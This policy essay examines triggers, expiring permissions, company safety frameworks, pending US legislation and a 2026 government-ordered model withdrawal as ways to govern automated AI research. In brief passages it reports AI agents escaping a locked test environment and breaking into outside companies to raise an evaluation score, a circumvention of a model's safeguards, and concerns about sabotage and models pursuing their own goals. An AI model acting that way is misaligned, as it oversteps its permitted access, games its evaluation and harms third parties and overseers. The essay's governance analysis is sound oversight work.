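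The faster time horizons grow, the less a measurement error shifts the date of a trigger. According to ErnestScribbler's analysis, METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large shifts the date by 4.3 months. A cautious government can add those months to its lead time, which lowers the twelve-month trigger from 16 hours to 7. If the original measurement was right, the government will have acted 4.3 months too early.

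Whether that is too cautious depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier option-value example, stopping safe research after the first stage gives up a gain of 80, while continuing unsafe research loses 900. With those numbers, the government should stop the research if it thinks the chance that it is unsafe is above 80/980, or about 8%. It should not wait for the certainty that scientists usually want before announcing a trend.

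### Preparing the response in advance

The simplest remedy for late triggers is to respond faster. People can shorten the time they take to measure a change, to decide what to do and to do it.

Measurement alone can take months. According to the dates in Bot Mutiny, METR took twelve weeks from starting work at Anthropic to publishing its assessment. At the current rate, the time horizon grows by about 70% in that period. Evaluators who stay inside a company and repeat the same tests every month could notice a change much sooner.

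To speed up decisions, IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines before anyone needs them. The guidelines would set levels of unacceptable risk, specify how much human oversight automated research requires, and describe how to move researchers and chips to other work without ruining the companies. IFP expects most of the benefit to come from the process of planning for the "day after" a sudden jump in ability. Officials who have rehearsed a decision will probably make it faster, though they could still spend months arguing over whether the situation matches the one they planned for.

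The last step is faster if the company has kept spare reviewers, a trusted older model and contracts that let it switch back. If all this cut the lead time from twelve months to three, the trigger for a 160-hour threshold would rise from 16 hours to 90, and research could continue nine months longer before anyone had to act. The gain is greater if growth accelerates. In the example where each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, the level above which no trigger works rises from 27 hours to about 400.

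Preparation is therefore useful under every growth law, and it takes few resources. But three months is an ambitious target. On the Thames, the Environment Agency had to double or triple its first estimate of how long planning would take, even though no competitors were trying to delay the work.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop saves the time a decision would take, because the company has already agreed that certain work will end when a signpost reaches its trigger.

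The main drawback is that a false alarm then stops research too. Requiring agreement between several signposts helps. Suppose each of three signposts gives a false alarm in 10% of reviews and misses a real danger in 20%. If research stops only when at least two of them reach their triggers, false alarms fall to about 3% and misses to about 10%. This assumes their errors are independent, but three figures calculated from one company's records could easily all be wrong for the same reason. Haasnoot and colleagues warn planners to correct for signposts that move together.

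Making the automatic stop short also helps. A two-week halt, with a full review before work resumes, disrupts work much less than an open-ended one, so a regulator can set the trigger lower. Companies may find this easier to accept because a mistaken reading would delay them by days rather than a year.

An automatic stop works best for things a company can switch off quickly, such as computing power for a training run. Independent evaluators would have to take the measurements, because a single reading could halt the work.

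### Speed limits

A speed limit gives people more time by slowing growth. If companies kept the doubling time at the long-run average of 210 days, models would take almost eighteen months instead of nine to get from 27 to 160 hours. The twelve-month trigger would then be 48 hours, which public models have not reached.

If growth makes further growth faster, a speed limit is the only remedy that keeps the doubling time from shrinking. With a speed limit, every sufficiently high threshold again has a usable trigger. People who think an explosion is likely therefore have more reason to want a speed limit than a carefully chosen trigger.

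A limit on the speed of AI progress would be difficult to enforce, because speed is so hard to measure that a regulator might learn of a violation long after it began. Indirect limits, such as a cap on computing power for research, are easier to check but control speed only roughly. A regulator would still need triggers in case progress was faster than expected.

### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

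Triggers share a weakness, which is that research continues if the people in charge miss the signal or can't agree. A permission with an expiry date makes stopping the default. The company may work under the current stage for, say, three months, and must then stop unless the regulator has renewed the permission, so delay no longer favours whoever wants to continue.

If the permission has an expiry date, the regulator only has to be sure that models won't reach the threshold before the permission expires and the company has wound down the work. With a term of three months, two weeks to wind down and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the regulator could renew the permission as long as the signpost was below about 51% of the threshold, or 82 hours in the example. Without an expiry date, a government that takes a year to decide would need a trigger at 16 hours. An expiry date therefore helps slow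 institutions most, as long as the company can stop in two weeks.

The permission's term has to shorten if progress speeds up. A regulator could set the permission to expire after three months or once the time horizon has risen by half, whichever comes first. Someone would then have to monitor the horizon between renewals.

Expiry dates also have drawbacks. Researchers can't easily plan a project that may lose its permission halfway through, and an understaffed regulator might let permission for harmless work lapse by accident. It is probably more likely that officials will start approving every application without examining it, after several uneventful renewals and with investors and customers depending on the next one. Although an expiry date protects the public when a regulator fails to act, it doesn't prevent this automatic approval. The company should therefore have to supply new evidence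 for each renewal, such as the results of recent comprehension audits, and the permission should end if it doesn't.

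## How AI companies' own triggers have held up

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have set triggers for themselves in voluntary documents called frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks are the closest thing to a trial of pre-set triggers for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had reached its trigger. The company had kept the trigger but had by then weakened the response that was once supposed to follow.

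### If-then commitments

Safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky described their general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place and, if those aren't ready, delay development or release until they are. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

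One of the people who developed the idea of company triggers with METR in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal was a "forcing function". If a company had declared a certain model unsafe to train without better protection, its staff would have a strong reason to build that protection in time. The commitment would act as a deadline for safety work as well as a brake on training. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed.

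A company can weaken such a commitment by redefining the ability that triggers it or by softening what it promises to do in response.

### The thresholds for AI research

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The entries for OpenAI and DeepMind describe the 2025 versions of those frameworks.

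| Framework | Threshold | Planned response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, tests of models' behaviour, published risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, "High" | Models help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security | Chief executive or a delegate, on internal advice |
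| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards are defined | As above |
| DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, for example by a factor of two | Stronger security and a response plan | Internal councils |
| DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security | Internal councils |

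Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled pace makes it 81 (9 × 9) times as effective. The company compares the current pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to bring still faster progress.

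Anthropic and DeepMind respond when the pace of progress roughly doubles, but OpenAI promised to halt only at five times the 2024 pace, unless it had already recognised a superhuman research agent. Three months at that pace would bring fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate, so much of the change OpenAI fears could happen before it had to stop. OpenAI's "High" threshold comes earlier but has no clear test. The company publishes how often its agents finish real research tasks, but reasonable people could disagree about what success rate would be equivalent to a good engineer's help.

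In each case the company judges itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. They need explicit approval from the board and the Trust if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

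### Seven revisions

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and DeepMind revised its own in February and September of that year. Anthropic has revised its policy seven times since the start of 2025, and its changes are easier to follow because it keeps a public log.

| Version | Change | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress. Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Earlier trigger, less preparation |
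| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its current security standard must withstand | Weaker response |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry | Weaker response, more reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that a doubling means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Narrower trigger than some readers might have assumed |
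| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger oversight |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | None for AI research |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled out cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Required the company to disclose redactions | Narrower trigger, more openness |

Anthropic had already removed its safety buffer in October 2024 because it could not say with confidence how large the buffer should be. Its first policy had set a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, much as a planner sets a trigger short of the point of failure. In its log of changes, Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to measure the buffer. Both admissions are believable, but this uncertainty is a reason to enlarge the buffer rather than remove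 it.

Anthropic's trigger for entry-level research lasted eleven months. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the danger that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But it wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had promised a report on sabotage risks whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, although a separate one for models capable of serious sabotage covers some of the same danger. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

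The July revision deals with a subtler case, in which a chip shortage would have cut progress to a third of its old pace, but AI assistance restores it to the old pace. AI has then tripled the speed of research compared with what people could have managed alone, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold exists to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is no sign of that. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could suddenly triple if the chip shortage ended.

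### The promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that this version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, and calls this a relaxation of the commitment.

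Version 3.0 made the exception the main principle. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The company now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

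Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company cannot show that its models are safe. In such a race, Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and it lacks the evidence about its competitors that the second promise requires. This is probably the most likely situation and the one in which a delay would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

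OpenAI and DeepMind have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and remains more protective than the rival. DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols, a condition that would leave no company obliged to act first if they all set it.

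GovAI gave the new Anthropic policy a qualified welcome. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not keep, and thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the policy and how other companies reacted. This is a fair defence of the disclosure, but in making it GovAI also concedes that the original promise was probably not credible, which weakens the case for relying on voluntary promises.

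### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic announced the news in its stock-market flotation documents, which Zinner (2026) compared line by line in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October 2026, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

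Acting on a forecast is sensible when growth is fast, because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

The declaration may still have been late. Cotra concluded from METR's report four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR considered it plausible that this had happened by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. If it had, Anthropic took 118 days to declare it, slightly longer than METR's time horizon now takes to double.

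Reaching the threshold called for the work listed in the first table but did not automatically stop any research. That work included keeping logs of all critical AI development, which the company's models would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic had finished one part of the programme almost three months early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards was ready on 6 October. The forcing function seems to have worked here, at least for a task that the company could complete without slowing its research.

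Anthropic may not yet have to arrange the outside review promised in its policy. It must arrange a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Since the company based its declaration on future models, it could argue that no existing model crosses it.

Anthropic then slowed down in ways its policy did not require. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. It also reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced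 models.

These delays matter in a race where, as Amodei wrote, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but they are short relative to the pace of progress. At the current doubling time, METR's time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. The delays are also much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project had suggested waiting before using a new model for research. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait experimental and could drop it at any time.

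Critics had faulted Anthropic's conduct even before these steps. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. When Anthropic floated a coordinated pause in June, it said that the leading companies would have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. The six-week delay is some evidence against his view, because Anthropic went first without requiring any rival to do the same.

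### Figures without limits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both published automation figures, but neither had said what values would trigger limits. For example, Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, but has not said whether 50% or 90% would change anything.

This still appears to be true. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, lists the July version as current, and the only pace that version specifies is a doubling of overall progress. The 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, regardless of the automation figures. OpenAI is not known to have set a limit for its agents' success rates either. The companies have therefore made their research easier to observe but have not committed to act on what observers see.

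### Models that stay inside the company

Many safeguards apply when a company releases a model, but automated AI research uses models before release. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules tied to public release therefore miss the risks of this research, and that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models. Serious harm can begin during testing. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

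OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself against such abilities. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, but a model a company considers too dangerous to sell could still help build its successor.

Anthropic's policy covers some internal use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. But the company can use the model throughout those 30 days. A trigger for automated AI research would have to apply before a company first uses a model for research, whether or not it plans to release the model.

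### Learning or erosion

A pathway is supposed to change as people learn. Officials on the Thames moved a deadline forward after recalculating how quickly the water would rise, which was a legitimate change. But a company can also change a trigger because complying has become expensive. Mengesha explains that this is likely because false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, and because managers dislike fixed rules that limit their discretion. Companies can give similar explanations for both kinds of change, so outsiders need a way to tell the two apart.

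When a company changes a trigger and cites new evidence about the danger or a faulty test, that suggests it has learned something. Anthropic's definitions of a doubling mostly meet this standard because they address real ambiguities. The February 2026 rewrite does not, because its main stated reason was what competitors might do. Anthropic may have been right about its competitors, but it had not discovered that its models were less dangerous.

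The timing of a revision can reveal pressure that the company's stated reason leaves out. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It replaced the entry-level research threshold two weeks after saying that it was hard to rule out having crossed it. It narrowed the acceleration threshold a week before the date on which METR thought its models might have crossed it. This looks bad, but there is an innocent explanation, which is that people find the flaws in a rule when they have to apply it. Revisions made long before a threshold is near deserve more trust because the company is under less pressure to weaken the rule.

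Anthropic's revisions have strengthened reporting and outside review, but since March 2025 none has made the company act earlier on automated AI research or do more once it has to act. If the company changed its rules only in response to new evidence, one would expect at least a few changes to make these requirements stricter, especially when progress was faster than most people had forecast.

Another test is whether a revised policy protects the old objective no less than the previous version did. Anthropic's earlier objective was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The current policy offers ambitious plans towards that objective but no longer guarantees it, so the February rewrite fails this test too.

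The best evidence that Anthropic acted in good faith is that it declared the acceleration threshold met four months after narrowing it and shortly before selling shares to the public. The data were uncertain enough that a company that only wanted to avoid its trigger could have kept disputing them. But candor is easier when a declaration does not force anyone to stop work, and the same announcement might have been much harder to make under the old rules.

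Companies could make these judgements easier by testing each new rule against the old one. Before a revision takes effect, an outside evaluator would apply both versions to the same evidence and publish whether each would have required action. The old rule would stay in force until the results were published. This would take little extra work, since the evaluators already inside Anthropic have most of the data they need. It would be especially useful for the next revision, which Anthropic will write after its threshold has already been met.

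## Giving triggers legal force and making them hold among rivals

A company that writes its own trigger can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Legislators could prevent this by putting the trigger into law. They would then have to decide who declares that a company has reached it, what happens to the research, and how the company gets its permission back. They would also have to deal with developers abroad, whom the law does not cover and who become more competitive whenever it holds a domestic company back.

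### What the law provides now

The main American laws on the most capable models are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. But IFP points out that neither law requires a company to disclose anything specific to automated AI research. Neither would have required OpenAI to reveal that its agents had broken into other companies' systems in July.

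In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess severe risks, including loss of control, and the code lists automating AI research among the capabilities they should consider. However, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

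In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 comes closest to a trigger for automated AI research. The bill would require developers to report an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The government would then know that a company had reached this point, but the report would not in itself limit the research.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more power. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on 23 July. Developers would have to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release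 or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the July text, a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days. A final order would generally last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

None of these bills has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

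In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like other rules tied to release, this requirement would not cover what the company does with the model beforehand.

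### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw its best models without any of these bills. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who thought the review period reasonable but asked what the government would learn about internal use. Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before officials knew of it.

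According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on 10 June for a stricter measure, mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk. One of the four was automated research that could accelerate the other three. At about the same time, Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for public use.

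Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer.

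The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a demonstration that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the danger. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that no independent party had validated the claim and that the government kept no public written record of its reasoning.

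The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Export rules cover the release of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as such a release, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but wanted Congress to supply meaningful standards and a defined process. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that no statute allowed the order.

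The Commerce Department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

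The episode shows that a company can switch off a released model within hours, so carrying out an order need not add much to the lead time. Almost everything else went badly because nobody had agreed on the rules beforehand. The government had not published the level of danger at which it would act, and it had no milder measure that clearly fitted the problem. Customers couldn't tell what would end the ban. Even people who thought the danger was real had reason to suspect the government of acting on a grudge, because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic for months.

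The order was also a poor tool for limiting research. As Anthropic described it, American employees could still use both models, and the company could have kept using them to build their successors. Foreign employees could not use either model, although some may have been needed to fix the problem.

The withdrawal changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in early July. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The United States therefore has something close to a permission system for releasing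 models, but it has no public triggers and no comparable system for internal research.

### Drafting a legal trigger

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether a risk is catastrophic and imminent. With a numerical trigger, politicians could have a narrower role. An independent evaluator could take the measurement, and an agency would have a few days to confirm it or explain in writing why it is wrong. If the agency did nothing, the measurement would stand.

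Evaluators for this job may be available soon. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors would have required developers to hire a government-licensed outside auditor. The SI Force, a White House body, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

The law must also distinguish measures that take effect automatically from those that officials decide on. A short halt to training runs or a ban on moving to the next stage could be automatic. Officials should decide on anything longer, choosing from a list of increasingly severe measures. Rasser proposes such a list for released models. A narrow weakness would require a repair and monitoring, more serious ones would lead to restricted access, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. For automated research, officials could first require more human review,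 then a return to the previous stage, then a halt.

Rasser also proposes deadlines. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the specific claim and could then impose a temporary measure. The measure would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days. At the current doubling time, METR's time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days, so that deadline is short enough to be useful. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows a final order to last up to 90 days. The time horizon grows by about three quarters in that period, so evidence from the start of the order may no longer describe the models at the end.

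Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it conflicts with a permission that lapses unless the company supplies new evidence. The law could combine the two by requiring the government to justify any restriction below the trigger, and requiring the company to show that its research could safely continue once the trigger is crossed.

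A company must be able to appeal, because otherwise it could lose months of work to an evaluator's mistake. The short automatic halt should stay in force during the appeal, since the lead time may otherwise run out before the court rules. Judges could probably decide quickly whether a measurement followed the agreed method, but they would find it much harder to decide whether a catastrophe was imminent. The law should also let people outside the company challenge an agency that ignores a trigger, because otherwise officials will face legal pressure only from companies that want limits relaxed.

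Clear authority from Congress would make the orders more secure. Rasser cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in a decision that relied on the doctrine. Courts have also rejected vague adaptive plans for water management, which is another reason to write the objective, the trigger and the response into the statute.

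The government should pay for the agency, because an agency funded by fees from a few companies depends on their continued business. By Rasser's count, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. That isn't enough to run frequent checks at several companies. Companies should bear the cost of a short halt, including a mistaken one, as they do when an inspector grounds an aircraft. But if halts are long and often mistaken, companies will put more effort into fighting the system than into meeting its conditions.

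Finally, before anyone has to stop work, the law should state the conditions for resuming it. These would include the tests the company must pass, who will run them and how long the agency has to respond. Permission could return in steps, as it did for Mythos 5, but it would depend on a published test rather than private negotiations between a minister and a chief executive.

### Capture and political misuse

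Critics of such an agency expect the companies to capture it. AI companies employ most of the experts, hold most of the data and could offer officials well-paid jobs. Rasser replies that the present system is captured, because in June one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's products. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, restrict their moves to and from industry, use several competing evaluators, and have the agency expire unless Congress renews it.

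These safeguards are sensible, but Rasser goes too far in claiming that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the status quo. A captured agency with clear legal powers could protect favoured companies for years, whereas the June order lasted 18 days. The case for the agency depends on whether outsiders could detect and correct its mistakes, so published findings matter more than its leaders' formal independence.

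Others worry more about politicians than companies. The James Madison Institute warns that any power to hold back models will become a political tool for a later administration. The Center for American Progress points out that under a secret system, a president could already give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay one company's release while approving a release from a competitor his family had invested in. The Center still thinks the government may need a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

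In June, OpenAI proposed a milder system in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not approve or block their release. This would prevent most political misuse, but if an evaluation went badly, the government would have to improvise orders, which is roughly what happened that month.

A numerical trigger is harder to misuse than a general power, because an official who wants to punish a company must first get an independent evaluator to report a false reading. But officials could still choose a measure that a disfavoured company is likely to exceed, or approve one company's return faster than another's. The same trigger and deadlines should therefore apply to every developer above a certain size, and officials should publish how long each decision took.

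### Why restraint fails among competitors

The Dutch government can raise a dike without worrying that Belgium will gain an advantage by leaving its own dike low. AI developers are in a different position. Suppose two companies each choose whether to keep to a limit or race past it. The numbers are invented:

- If both race, each earns 50 and expects 40 in damage from accidents.
- If both keep to the limit, each earns 40 and expects 5 in damage.
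- If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 10, and each expects 25 in damage.

The table gives the net result for company A, then for company B.

| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 35, 35 | −15, 55 |
| **A races** | 55, −15 | 10, 10 |

A planner in charge of both companies would keep to the limit, because 35 each is better than 10 each. But A does better by racing whether or not B does, since it gets 55 instead of 35 if B holds back and 10 instead of −15 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race, even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

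A penalty can change the result if it makes a company expect to lose more than 25 by breaking the limit, because keeping to the limit is then better whatever the other company does. The penalty has to be more than 50 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than 250 if they catch one in ten. A government can impose such penalties on companies in its own country, and IFP thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible without any new technology.

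Even a domestic limit could penalise caution if it relied on companies' own figures, because the company that measured itself most honestly would reach the trigger first. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish more about their automation than they have to, and a limit based on self-reported figures would give them a reason to stop. Regulators could avoid this by having the same evaluators measure every large developer in the same way, and by treating any company that refuses access as if it had reached the trigger.

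### How long one country could hold back

A national limit leaves out foreign developers. If the leaders stopped and their followers carried on at the same speed, the followers would catch up after a period equal to their present lag. If the leaders only slowed down, catching up would take:

lag / (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the leaders' speed as a fraction of the followers' speed. If the leaders move at half the followers' speed, their lead lasts twice as long as it would if they stopped.

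Estimates of the lag range from about three to eight months. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight (downloadable) model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind in general. It thinks tighter export controls and measures against copying could, in the best case, extend the American lead to more than two years.

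| Lag | Leaders stop | Leaders go at half speed | Leaders go at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6–7 months (Epoch AI, cybersecurity) | 6–7 months | 12–14 months | 30–35 months |
| 8 months (IFP) | 8 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| 24 months (IFP's best case) | 24 months | 48 months | 120 months |

After a complete American halt, someone else would therefore reach the same level in three to eight months. That is enough time to fix a specific fault or finish a review, but not to do the many years of safety research that some supporters of a ban want. A moderate slowdown could last much longer. A company that stopped alone would have less time than any row shows, because its American rivals are usually closer behind than the Chinese ones.

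The table probably understates the lead in some ways. Leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and their followers learn partly by training on the answers of released models, so followers might slow down if the leaders stopped releasing new ones. But the table probably overstates the lead in another way, because a rival that stole a model's weights could catch up almost at once. The lag is also a poor measure of how fast each side can automate its research, because that depends heavily on chips, and the United States has far more of them.

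### Shared triggers and a registry of plans

Rivals could agree to act at the same trigger, so that each would know it was not giving up its position alone. They would need to measure the trigger in the same way and have a clear idea of where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which people contribute to a common fund to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. An agreed trigger might therefore help even if it is somewhat wrong, because each side could see when the others were supposed to act.

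Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a first step. A public authority would maintain a list of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a dated plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans and suggest improvements. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

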